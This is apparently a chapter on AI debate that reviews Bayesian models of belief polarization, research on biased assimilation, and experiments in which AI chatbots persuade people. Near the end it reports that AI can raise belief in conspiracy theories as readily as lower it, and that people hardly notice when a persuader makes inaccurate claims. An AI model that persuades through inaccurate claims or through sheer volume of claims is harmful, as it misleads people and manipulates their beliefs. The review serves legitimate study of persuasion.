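In the example so far, both judges lower their belief in the remedy, though by different amounts. The same evidence can also move two ideal reasoners in opposite directions, as Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) show in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*. In their example, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and see that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while Bob thinks Jones is playing white and concludes that Jones is.

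A small change to the remedy example has the same effect. Suppose both judges think that drug companies run the untrustworthy trials and mainly try to discredit remedies that work. Untrustworthy trials then report "no effect" with probability 0.9 if the remedy works, but only 0.5 if it does not. After one such report, the trusting judge's probability that the remedy works falls from 0.80 to 0.46, while the distrustful judge's rises from 0.80 to 0.86. The judges still agree about how each kind of trial behaves, and differ only in how likely they think trials are to be trustworthy.

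Jern and colleagues show that the same evidence cannot move two ideal reasoners in opposite directions if they differ only in their prior belief about the claim, because they would agree on the likelihood ratio. For them to move in opposite directions, some background factor must affect the evidence other than through the claim. Trust in the source is one such factor, and who is playing white in a chess game is another.

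Jern and colleagues apply this to a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two conflicting studies of whether it deters crime, and each group became more confident in its own view. Suppose each reader believes that most experts disagree with them, and that studies are as likely to come out one way as the other when the experts are wrong. Two conflicting studies are then evidence that the experts are wrong, and so each reader takes them as support for their own view. With the probabilities Jern and colleagues chose, a supporter's probability that the death penalty deters crime rises from 0.80 to about 0.88, and an opponent's falls from 0.20 to about 0.12.

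Jern and colleagues say that their experiment cannot rule out that participants reasoned this way, but they do not claim that participants did. To check whether such cases depend on carefully chosen numbers, they assigned random probabilities to the three kinds of structure that allow divergence. Divergence occurred in roughly 5 to 12 percent of trials, so it can be rational but is not typical. A debate judge who becomes more confident in the wrong answer after hearing good evidence is therefore not necessarily biased.

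### When opinions must converge

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem in 1962 that seems to imply that disagreements like these will eventually disappear. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarizes it as "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data."

The theorem concerns two people who see the same endless stream of data and update by Bayes' rule. They may start with very different probabilities, but they must agree on which events are possible. Each should then expect, with probability 1, that their forecasts of the rest of the stream will converge.

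QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* illustrates this kind of convergence with a coin that lands heads 65 percent of the time. One person initially expects heads 11 percent of the time and another expects it 89 percent of the time. After 600 flips, their forecasts for the next flip are only about one percentage point apart. (For a coin whose bias is fixed in this way, the guarantee comes from a related theorem.)

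The two remedy judges meet the theorem's conditions, since neither gives any possibility a probability of zero. If the remedy does not work, they will come to agree about the data, and both will give a probability of 0.9 to a "no effect" result in the next trial. But they will still disagree about what the results mean, with one giving a probability of 0.29 that the remedy works and the other 0.78.

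In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) distinguish agreeing on future signals from agreeing on the fact behind them. They show that even slight doubt about how to interpret signals can leave two people in substantial disagreement forever, depending on how much probability they give to extreme possibilities. More evidence can also make people doubt its source. In one of their examples, traces of radioactive material at three sites in a country might look like proof of a secret weapons program, but if inspectors found traces everywhere, they would start to suspect their instruments.

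*Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025) shows that two people can move apart on several questions at once, and stay apart, if the data can never distinguish the truth from some alternative. In one example, two people learn that the best policies on the economy and immigration are either both liberal or both conservative, but not which. The person who leaned liberal raises the probability that the liberal policy is best on each question from 0.625 to 0.75, and the person who leaned conservative moves toward the conservative policies by the same amount.

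Similarly, the trial reports show that the distrustful judge must be wrong about the remedy if trials are trustworthy, but not which belief to give up. Each judge then keeps the belief they hold more firmly. To settle the matter, a debater needs evidence that bears separately on either the remedy or the trustworthiness of trials, as the painkiller trials do.

### Zero probabilities and missing concepts

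Suppose a third judge assigns zero probability to trials being trustworthy. A trial report then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it does not change this judge's belief in the remedy. The painkiller examples do not change the judge's view of trials either, because nine times zero is zero. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can revise a probability of 0 or 1. One way to represent a hinge proposition is therefore to give it a probability of 1.

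The theorem excludes such cases by requiring people to agree on what is possible. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, object that this assumes a lot of agreement from the start. The requirement also has little to do with how close two opinions seem. Someone who gives a claim a probability of one in a million nearly agrees with someone who gives it zero, but only the first can ever learn that it is true.

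Nielsen and Stewart also discuss the philosopher John Earman's suggestion that shared decisions about what to rule out help define a scientific community. That would explain why scientists in the same field tend to converge, but only by making some of their agreement part of the definition of a community. It gives a debater little reason to expect agreement from a judge who belongs to a different community.

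A missing concept is a different problem, because Bayes' rule can only shift confidence among possibilities a person already recognizes. A judge who has never considered that back pain often eases without treatment has not given that idea any probability, not even a low one. Jern and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that both people agree on which variables are relevant.

Introducing the concept can have a large effect. Suppose the judge first gave odds of 1 to 2 that the remedy worked, then took it and felt better. They thought the probability of feeling better was 0.8 if the remedy worked and only 0.1 if it did not. This likelihood ratio of 8 raised their odds to 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.8. The debater then explains that back pain often goes away by itself, and the judge raises the probability of feeling better if the remedy does not work from 0.1 to 0.6. The likelihood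 ratio falls to 1.33, the odds to 2 to 3, and the judge's probability that the remedy works to 0.4.

The debater has achieved more with this explanation than any number of trials could have with the distrustful judge. But Bayes' rule gives the judge no reason to accept the new concept or choose 0.6. That step is closer to the change of concept that Godden and Brenner describe.

### What the model leaves out

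An ideal Bayesian already knows every logical consequence of their beliefs, so a debater could never catch such a judge in a contradiction like the one in the argument about the neighbor's copper bracelet. Much of a real debate consists of pointing out things the judge could have worked out but did not, and the model leaves this out. The calculations also assume that the debater quoted the trial accurately and did not pick it out of ten others that found the opposite. A real judge has to decide how far to trust the debaters as well as the trials.

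People also seem to consider fewer possibilities than ideal reasoners would. Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, repeated an experiment by Jern and colleagues with 314 adults, who used test results to judge which of two types of disease a patient had. In one condition, ideal reasoners with opposite starting beliefs would have moved further apart. About 45 percent of participants in that condition became more confident in their initial view, compared with about 31 percent in a control condition, but the average change in confidence was no larger than in the control. A model that tracked only two hypotheses at a time fit the answers best. This is mildly encouraging for debate, since limited attention made people diverge less than ideal reasoners would.

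The standard model also implies that people cannot predict which way their own opinions will move. A report of "no effect" would move the distrustful judge to 0.785, and a report that the remedy works would move the judge to 0.88. Weighted by how likely the judge thinks each report is, these average exactly 0.80, where the judge started. Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, notes that people often can predict how their opinions will drift, and that differences in trust or background beliefs cannot make this rational under the standard assumptions. Dorst instead appeals to ambiguous evidence, meaning evidence that has no obvious rational response. A judge weighing two skilled debaters will often face evidence of this kind.

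Finally, the model assumes that judges care only about being right. *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) simulates two agents with the same prior belief and the same evidence, but with preferences for opposite conclusions. When those preferences carried enough weight, the agents' final beliefs differed significantly, even though they agreed about the sources. Gelpí and colleagues looked for a similar effect in 1,206 people by telling some of them that one answer would raise their taxes. This did not significantly change how they revised their beliefs after seeing the test results, and models without motivated reasoning fit the data better. However, a hypothetical tax increase is a weaker motive than a judge's attachment to a remedy they believe cured them.

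## How people weigh arguments against their beliefs

Under Bayes' rule, two careful judges can give the same trial very different weight. Since the 1970s, psychologists and political scientists have measured how much weight people give to arguments they disagree with. People consistently rate such arguments as weak, but usually move a little toward them.

### The death penalty experiment

Much of this research responds to the 1979 experiment on capital punishment by Lord, Ross and Lepper. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and selected 48 with firm views, half in favor of the death penalty and half against. Each student read about two fictional studies with conflicting results on whether the death penalty deters murder. For each study, the students first saw a card giving only the result, then a fuller description with criticisms and replies. After the card and again after the description,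 they reported how far their views had shifted, on a scale from −8 to 8. They also rated how convincing each study was.

Supporters of the death penalty rated the study that found deterrence 1.4 for convincingness on average, and the other study −1.8. Opponents rated them −2.1 and 0.1. Psychologists use the term biased assimilation for this tendency to accept evidence that fits one's view and discount equally good evidence that does not. After reading everything, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favor and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against, a divergence known as attitude polarization.

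After reading only the result card for a study that found no deterrence, supporters reported moving 0.7 points against the death penalty, but after reading the full description, with the study's details and criticisms, they reported moving 0.7 points in favor. Opponents showed the same reversal with the study that did find deterrence. Both groups shifted toward an unwelcome result until they had material for dismissing it, and in an AI debate the opposing debater's job is to provide such material.

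### Why unwelcome arguments look weaker

In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (1996), Edwards and Smith proposed that reading an argument automatically brings related beliefs to mind. In their account, if the argument conflicts with those beliefs, the reader deliberately searches memory for something that undermines it, and anything they find lowers their rating of the argument. An argument that fits the reader's beliefs does not set off this search. Edwards and Smith call this tendency a disconfirmation bias.

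A simpler explanation is that people know more arguments for their own side. If so, they should come up with the same amount of material whether the argument they read supports or opposes their belief. If they instead search deliberately for objections to opposing arguments, they should spend longer on those arguments and produce more objections.

To test this, Edwards and Smith asked 54 University of Michigan students to rate 14 short arguments, one on each side of seven issues. A typical argument was that the death penalty should be abolished because innocent people might be executed. Students were told to judge only how well the conclusion followed from the premise, not whether it was true. On five of the issues, they rated unwelcome arguments as roughly half as strong as welcome ones and spent longer reading them. Ratings and reading times did not differ reliably on the other two, breath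 tests for drivers' alcohol levels and death sentences for minors. Students later had three minutes to write down their thoughts about each conclusion. On most issues they wrote more when they disagreed, and most of what they wrote was objections.

Judges are right to scrutinize unwelcome arguments closely, but they fail to do the same for welcome ones. Debate could help, because the opposing debater looks for flaws the judge would not have looked for. But the judge will find those objections unwelcome too, and may scrutinize them as hard as other unwelcome arguments.

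Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, tested whether people can set their views aside when asked to. In two experiments, 126 and 136 students from introductory politics courses rated four arguments for and four against either gun control or affirmative action. The arguments came from the publications of political parties and interest groups. Taber and Lodge repeatedly asked the students to be objective, and the students expected to have to explain the controversy to others. Those with strong views or a lot of political knowledge still rated the arguments for their own side higher.

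In another task, students could open 8 of 16 hidden arguments, each labeled with its source, and they tended to choose sources they expected to agree with. Taber and Lodge also found that attitudes became more extreme, especially among students who felt most strongly or knew most about politics. This is a problem for debate because anyone recruiting judges would want people who are interested and well informed.

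However, the arguments in these experiments were familiar. A student who had already found a flaw in a popular argument for gun control would be right to rate it low. Stanley, Henne and colleagues (2019) raise this objection in *Resistance to Position Change, Motivated Reasoning, and Polarization* and try to avoid it by using less prominent issues, such as fracking and the gold standard. They asked 3,001 people online to take a position, rate reasons from 1 to 9, and then choose a position again.

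Of the 1,000 people who read eight reasons on each side, only 85 changed their position. Those who kept their position rated the reasons for it more highly than the reasons against it. A group of 234 people who said that no reasons had influenced their first choice did the same, which is hard to explain by earlier deliberation. People who changed sides showed no clear preference for either set of reasons.

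### Comparing belief with argument quality

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems true. Psychologists first studied it with logic problems, where people often accept an invalid argument because they believe its conclusion. Deans-Browne and Singmann, in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* (2025), looked for it in political arguments like those people post on social media.

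*People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) describes three experiments in which participants rated how true they thought eight political claims were and how good one argument about each claim was. Good arguments gave strong evidence for the claim, while bad ones relied on weak support, such as restating the claim or noting that a well-known person agreed with it. Participants could tell the difference, but their ratings of the arguments depended more on whether they agreed with the conclusion. In the first experiment, agreement had about three times as much effect as quality.

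The third experiment included arguments that contradicted themselves. For each topic, Deans-Browne and Singmann arranged almost the same sentences in two orders, with opposite conclusions. Left- and right-leaning participants each preferred the version whose conclusion matched their politics. *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an argument for legal abortion that says, halfway through, that abortion treats human lives as disposable. The 152 participants in that study rated such arguments above appeals to authority. In a debate, the opponent could at least point out the contradiction.

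The finding that belief matters more than quality depends partly on how far apart the beliefs are and how bad the bad arguments are. *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments* (Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, 2025) repeated the rating task with 112 people. On a six-point scale, good arguments scored 0.68 points higher than self-contradictory ones. Ratings rose by 0.20 points with each step toward agreement on a seven-point belief scale, a difference of 1.2 points between people at opposite ends. A good argument made up for about three and a half steps of disagreement. Quality would have looked more important if the bad arguments had been worse or the readers' beliefs had been closer together.

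Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues also found no sign that people were worse at telling good arguments from bad ones when they disagreed with the conclusion. This is more encouraging for debate than the main result. If a biased judge still prefers better arguments to worse ones, each debater has a reason to improve their arguments, although the bias may decide who wins.

### Calling an argument weak and still moving

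A person can think an argument is weak and still be moved by it. Suppose one person gives a herbal remedy a 0.80 probability of working, another gives it 0.20, and both read about a trial that found no effect. The believer finds the trial less convincing than the skeptic does. The believer thinks its result is 0.7 times as likely if the remedy works as if it does not, while the skeptic puts the ratio at 0.6. By Bayes' rule, the believer's probability falls to 0.74 and the skeptic's to 0.13. They still disagree about both the trial and the remedy, but each has lowered their probability by six or seven percentage points.

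An experimenter who asked people only how convincing the trial was would find biased assimilation. To find out whether beliefs moved, the experimenter would have to measure each person's belief before and after, and compare people who read the trial with people who did not.

As Taber and Lodge point out, the 1979 experiment by Lord and colleagues asked students to report how much their own attitudes had changed, and did not compare attitudes measured before and after. A supporter of capital punishment who is asked how their view has changed may report their current view instead. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found biased assimilation and polarization on capital punishment when people reported their own change, but several attempts to find polarization with before-and-after measurements failed. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao count a change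 as polarization only when someone moves from a moderate position to a more extreme one, not when someone neutral forms an opinion. They found that people do polarize after reading mixed evidence, but not often.

The experiment also had no comparison group, because every student read both studies. An exact repeat with 118 people online in 2014 produced much the same pattern of ratings. The self-reported shifts went in the same directions as in the original but were considerably larger. But the researchers also randomly assigned other participants in the same project to receive different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence. In that group, both supporters and opponents of the death penalty moved toward the evidence they received, however the researchers measured the change.

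The political scientist Alexander Coppock calls this pattern "persuasion in parallel." Opposed groups shift in the same direction by similar amounts. This is easy to mistake for stubbornness because the groups end up about as far apart as they began.

#### The backfire effect

Some researchers suspected that correcting a false belief could make people more confident in it, which is called the backfire effect. People would become more confident even though all the evidence they were shown contradicted their belief, whereas the polarization in the death penalty experiment followed evidence on both sides. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported the backfire effect in 2010. As Stanley and colleagues describe that work, people who read a correction about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq rarely changed their minds and tended to become more certain.

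Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later tried to produce the backfire effect on dozens of political issues, and found that people generally moved toward the facts, even unwelcome ones. Backfire may still happen in particular cases, and the previous section showed that it could even be rational for someone who thinks a source exists to discredit the truth. But a debater who quotes good evidence need not expect it to make the judge's beliefs less accurate.

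Two of the studies above report that people became more extreme or more confident after reading both sides, and neither is easy to dismiss. Taber and Lodge used six questions to measure attitudes before and after, and their arguments were more provocative than those in earlier research. But all their participants read or chose among arguments, so we can't tell how attitudes would have changed without them. Stanley and colleagues found rising confidence among people who kept their position. Leaving out people who lost enough confidence to switch makes an increase more likely to appear.

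#### What parallel movement does to a verdict

In the remedy example, the believer moved in the right direction but would still vote for the remedy. Someone who began at 0.55 and read the trial as the believer did would fall to 0.46 and switch sides. So a shift of a few points changes almost no verdicts except those of judges who began near the middle. This may be one reason so few people in the experiment by Stanley and colleagues changed position.

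How a debate records the judge's decision therefore matters. If the judge only names a winner, the correct debater gets no reward for moving the believer from 0.80 to 0.74. If the reward depends on the judge's stated probability, a better argument earns the debater more even when they lose. The opponent still gets most of the reward, so a debater free to choose a side would do better to defend what this judge already believes.

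### Group identity or prior belief?

The experiments so far show that people rate unwelcome arguments as weaker, but not why they do so. One possible explanation is motivated reasoning, in which the conclusion a person wants to reach influences how they reason. The legal scholar Dan Kahan believes the motive is often loyalty to a group.

Kahan starts by observing that Americans who value equality and community tend to think that vaccinating schoolgirls against human papillomavirus protects women's health, and that letting people carry concealed handguns increases crime. Americans who value hierarchy and individualism tend to think the opposite about both. The two questions are logically unrelated, so we would not expect evidence alone to sort people this way.

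Kahan's answer is identity-protective reasoning. One person's opinion about gun policy has almost no effect on crime, but the wrong opinion can lose them the respect of friends and colleagues. People therefore have a reason to assess evidence in whatever way keeps them in agreement with their group. On this account, people who reason well should be better at defending their group's position, which fits what Taber and Lodge found among students who knew a lot about politics.

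Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reply that many experiments cannot distinguish this motive from a difference in prior beliefs. In a typical design, researchers randomly give Democrats and Republicans evidence that favors one party's view or the other's, and find that members of each party judge evidence for their own side more favorably. Random assignment gives both groups the same mix of evidence, but it doesn't remove differences in what they already believed. Someone who has read for years that gun control fails has reason to doubt a study that finds it works, whether or not they care about any party. In a working paper on climate change, Bago and colleagues add that there is only correlational evidence that people use their reasoning ability to protect an identity.

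The disconfirmation bias doesn't settle the question either. Edwards and Smith note that a wish to defeat the argument might trigger the search for objections, but their model doesn't require such a wish. The remedy judge also discounts trials, even though back pain isn't a partisan issue.

Newer experiments try to separate the two causes. *Simple Logic Warnings Improve Climate Argumentation Across Prior Beliefs and Political Identities* describes three studies with 3,000 people, in which the researchers independently varied whether an argument was logical and which side it took. In a neutral setting, prior beliefs affected ratings most, and party and logic affected them less. The researchers then surrounded the arguments with hostile partisan attacks, which should make people more protective of their group, but partisan bias did not increase. Participants relied less on their prior beliefs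 and gave lower ratings to arguments they would otherwise have favored. Short warnings that an argument might contain a fallacy helped people tell strong arguments from weak ones, which suggests that an opposing debater could help in the same way.

*The partisan penalty* gives more support to Kahan. In four studies, 4,406 people rated reasons for and against political positions. In one study, the researchers labeled each reason with a party. People rated the same reason lower when it carried the other party's label, and the ratings reversed when the researchers swapped the labels. Group loyalty would produce this result, but a label is also evidence about the source. A reader who thinks one party argues carelessly may trust its reasons less, just as students in Hahn and colleagues' experiment trusted a circular email less than *Science*.

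Another result from *The partisan penalty* is more directly relevant to frameworks. Participants gave lower ratings to reasons from supporters of the other party even when both had reached the same conclusion, so disagreement about the conclusion cannot explain the lower ratings. The two groups seem to differ partly over what counts as a good reason. Experiments on agreement with the conclusion would not detect this difference.

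Prior beliefs seem to explain more of the pattern than group identity does, at least for climate change, though identity probably adds something when party labels are shown. If the judge is protecting an identity, it may be enough to remove the cues that tell them which side their group is on. But if the judge has different prior beliefs about trials, the correct debater has to change those beliefs, perhaps with examples like the painkiller trials.

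### Ideology and the winners of online debates

Most of these experiments used single arguments or short lists of reasons. *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion* (Durmus and Cardie, 2018) studied a format closer to AI debate, using 67,315 written debates from debate.org with 198,759 votes by readers. Two people argued opposite sides of a claim, usually over three or more rounds. Readers recorded their own position before and after the debate and scored the debaters on qualities such as how convincing their arguments were.

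Durmus and Cardie tried to predict how individual readers would respond to debates. For debates between an atheist and a Christian, they predicted which debater had convinced each reader who changed position. For debates between a liberal and a conservative, they predicted which debater a reader would give more points. Some of their models used only how well the reader's ideology and opinions matched each debater's. Others used only the language of the debate, such as its length, its politeness and whether it cited evidence. The table shows how often their best models predicted correctly.

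| What the model predicted | Topics | Always guessing the more common winner | Match between reader and debater | Language of the debate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who changed the reader's position | Religion | 56.1% | 65.4% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| Who changed the reader's position | All | 57.3% | 63.0% | 61.0% | 65.7% |
| Who received more points | Politics | 50.9% | 80.4% | 59.6% | 81.8% |
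| Who received more points | All | 51.8% | 74.0% | 56.9% | 75.2% |

Durmus and Cardie conclude that prior beliefs matter more than language. This is clearly true of the points readers awarded. In political debates, whether a reader shared an ideology with each debater was enough on its own to predict the reader's choice four times out of five. The conclusion is much less clear for readers who changed their minds, because in debates about religion, language predicted who had convinced them just as well as shared belief did.

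This difference resembles the one between how people rate an argument and whether they move toward its position. Readers' scores followed their politics more closely than changes of position followed ideology. The comparison is only suggestive, because one set of predictions concerned religion and the other politics, and because people who change their minds are an unusual group. If it holds up, judges' ideology would affect the verdict more when they are asked which debater argued better than when they are asked what they now believe.

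An AI debate would also differ from debate.org in ways that might reduce the effect of ideology. Readers on the website could see the debaters' profiles, including their political and religious views, but a judge need not know anything about two AI debaters except what they argue. *Exploring the Role of Argument Structure in Online Debate Persuasion* (2020) cites earlier evidence that a debater's skill, estimated from the text of their past debates, also helps predict whether they will convince the audience. But Durmus and Cardie had no measure of which debater was right, so their results cannot show whether the readers who changed their minds ended up closer to the truth.

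## What a long conversation changes, and for how long

Most experiments in the previous section gave people a few written arguments, which changed their views only slightly. Someone who reads a written argument and thinks of an objection can't get a reply. Since 2024, researchers have had AI systems argue with people one to one, and people's views have often shifted much more. These conversations are long only compared with a paragraph of text, since a typical one took 14 minutes in the main contest between AI and expert human persuaders.

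### Arguing with people who believe conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories make a hard test, because a believer can treat contrary evidence as part of the cover-up. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suggested that earlier corrections might have failed for a simpler reason, which is that the evidence was too weak and too generic. An AI model can answer the particular reasons a believer gives. They tested this with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, in two experiments that followed roughly the same steps:

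1. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they found convincing.
2. The AI condensed this into a short statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100.
3. Participants had a three-round conversation with the AI. It argued against the theory with some of them and discussed an unrelated topic with the rest, who served as the control group.
4. Participants rated the statement again. In the first experiment, the researchers also contacted them after ten days and after two months.

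The conversations reduced belief by about 20 percent of its starting level, so a person who began at 80 would typically end near 64. The reduction was still present two months later and occurred even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of the AI's claims true and none false.

*Science*, which published this study, issued an expression of concern after the researchers reported problems with their data. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the public dataset contained extra rows from a code-merging error, and that the analysis had not screened participants as the paper described. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data covering 2,094 people, of whom 2,044 had given complete ratings before and after the conversation. The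 original paper had reported 2,190. The main findings held, including the 20 percent reduction and its persistence. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that Brendan Nyhan, who co-wrote the first report of the backfire effect, has reproduced the results with students in two independent experiments.

A 20 percent reduction is large for this field, but a person whose belief fell from 80 to 64 still thinks the theory is probably true.

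Responses also varied widely around the average. Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, examined how visitors responded to DebunkBot, the researchers' public version of the chatbot. After the conversation, 61 percent were less certain of their theory, 23 percent had not moved, and 17 percent were more certain. The most common pair of answers, given by 9 percent, was 100 both before and after. The website had no control group, and its visitors were mostly well-educated Democrats, some of whom were probably joking, so their answers are a poor guide to the size of the effect. They do show that many people can be just as certain after talking to a chatbot as they were before.

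Dollman also tried the chatbot and found it too reactive, because it answered the points a visitor raised instead of leading with its best evidence. It became more convincing when Dollman asked for the piece of evidence most damaging to the theory. This is one person's impression, but a debater has a similar choice between answering every point and pressing the most important one.

### Spillover to other beliefs

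Participants also rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories, such as the claim that the moon landing was fake. Belief in theories unrelated to the conversation fell too, so something more general than belief in the theory discussed may have changed. This is the closest these experiments come to measuring a change of framework.

But spillover does not require a new standard of evidence. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.8 to the general idea that powerful groups routinely hide their crimes. They think any particular conspiracy theory has a 0.9 probability of being true if that idea is right and 0.2 if it is wrong, so they give each of two theories a probability of 0.76. The AI then presents evidence against the first theory that is 0.3 times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the person's probability for the first theory falls to 0.49 and for the general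 idea to 0.63. Their probability for the second theory falls from 0.76 to 0.64, even though nobody has mentioned it.

This person has weighed evidence the same way throughout. Their general suspicion has weakened, and if that suspicion affects how much they trust official sources, part of their framework has changed. But they may still think one anonymous witness outweighs an official inquiry.

An experimenter could test whether people's standards had changed by showing them a new theory supported only by an anonymous witness and asking how much weight the witness deserves. If they had, people who had argued with the AI should give the witness less weight than people in the control group. The ratings of the 15 theories cannot show whether standards changed. Those ratings could also have fallen because some participants guessed what the researchers hoped to see and lowered all their ratings.

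A conversation about a factual claim can also affect how people feel about a group. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, published by the Anti-Defamation League, which supported the research, reports that fact-based conversations with a chatbot durably reduced belief in these theories and made participants more favorable toward Jews. The change in belief seems to have carried over to attitudes, but this result doesn't show how participants would judge evidence on another subject.

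### Which parts of the conversation matter

A conversation with a chatbot combines many things that might persuade someone, including facts, a polite tone, attention to the person's own reasons and the appearance of neutrality. *Just the Facts* (2026) varies these features to see which ones the effect depends on. In one version, the researchers told participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. In another, they presented the exchange as a debate. They also changed when participants rated their belief, in case people gave inflated ratings just after explaining why they held it. An experiment with 1,297 people covered eight versions of the conversation, and the paper reports that the reduction in belief was robust to most of the changes.

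To argue from inside is to start from premises the other person already accepts, which suggests that a debater should tailor arguments to the judge's values. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tried something similar with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US presidential election. One chatbot tailored its information to the participant's claim, and another tailored its response to the participant's values. Both reduced belief more than an unrelated conversation or a plain statement that the claim was wrong, and the two chatbots' effects did not differ significantly.

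So tailoring to values had no detectable added effect here, although both chatbots also checked facts and addressed the claim in the participant's own words. The result does not show that shared premises are useless. Someone who thinks an election was stolen usually accepts that vote counts and court records could in principle settle the question. The remedy judge is a harder case because they reject the kind of evidence offered.

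Larger experiments on political issues also suggest that information is what persuades people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared eight persuasion strategies in the UK. Conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a single written message from the same model. Simon (2026) explains in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that the research covered more than 42,000 people and 19 models, and that the AI persuaded best when instructed to include many facts. Personalizing the arguments to people's attitudes and demographics made little difference.

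### AI against champion debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human experts in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Participants did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI.

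The human debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues by vote, each did about eight hours of paid research, and they competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

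| Persuaders | Number | Average shift compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Champion debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual human did better than the AI average once the researchers allowed for chance. The AI also changed more people's overall position, often enough that it would reverse many verdicts if judges responded the same way. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the different groups of human persuaders.

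In a fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person over the control group, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence. These donations are a useful check on the ratings because participants gave up real money, though at most £1 each.

#### The quantity of information

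The AI wrote 294 words per message and began replying in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

The slower AI also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Participants rated the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower out of 100. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by roughly half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of factual claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how persuasive each group was.

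The limits on the AI are strong evidence that volume matters, because the researchers assigned participants at random to the slow or the fast version. The evidence that factual claims in particular matter is weaker. Shorter messages leave less room for both claims and explanation, and a correlation across 13 group averages can't separate their effects, although claims did predict persuasion better than word count when the researchers considered both. Human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, values or open questions than on facts in 71 percent of their conversations, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the others.

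Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible reasons why more claims persuade more. Each claim might add a little support. A longer list might be more likely to include the one claim that convinces a particular person. Or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims on it. We can't tell from their data which reason is right, but the difference matters for a judge with an unusual framework. If the second is right, an AI debater that makes 37 claims has a fair chance of including something like the pain diary, which the remedy judge's own standards support. If the third is right, the judge is persuaded by the number of claims rather than their content.

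Some results fit the third reason uncomfortably well. Participants hardly noticed inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader had made things up. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) also found that AI can raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it.

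These experiments resemble consultancy more than debate, because the persuader has no opponent. In a debate, the other side can write as much and as quickly. Carro and colleagues allowed each debater 300 words, about as many as the human debaters in these experiments wrote in a whole conversation. A limit like that probably removes most of the advantage of writing more, but it also gives the correct debater fewer chances to find an argument that fits the judge.

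### Do people argue back?

The search for objections that Edwards and Smith described may be weaker when an AI makes the unwelcome argument. In experiments that Tomaino (2026) describes in *From People to Prompts*, participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was another participant. In fact, an AI wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial view.

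People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and moved further toward its position. In pilot studies, participants said an AI was harder to persuade than a person, often because they thought it had either no real opinion or a fixed one. They apparently saw little point in trying to change its mind, and so raised fewer of the objections that would have protected their own view.

This does not seem to happen with every kind of belief. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes a study of 955 people who discussed a conspiracy theory or another belief that most experts would reject. The conversations reduced belief whether or not people recognized their partner as an AI. Perhaps people had already prepared a defense of a belief they cared about, whereas few have ever had to defend exercising in the evening. The quality of the evidence may also matter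 more when the question has a factual answer.

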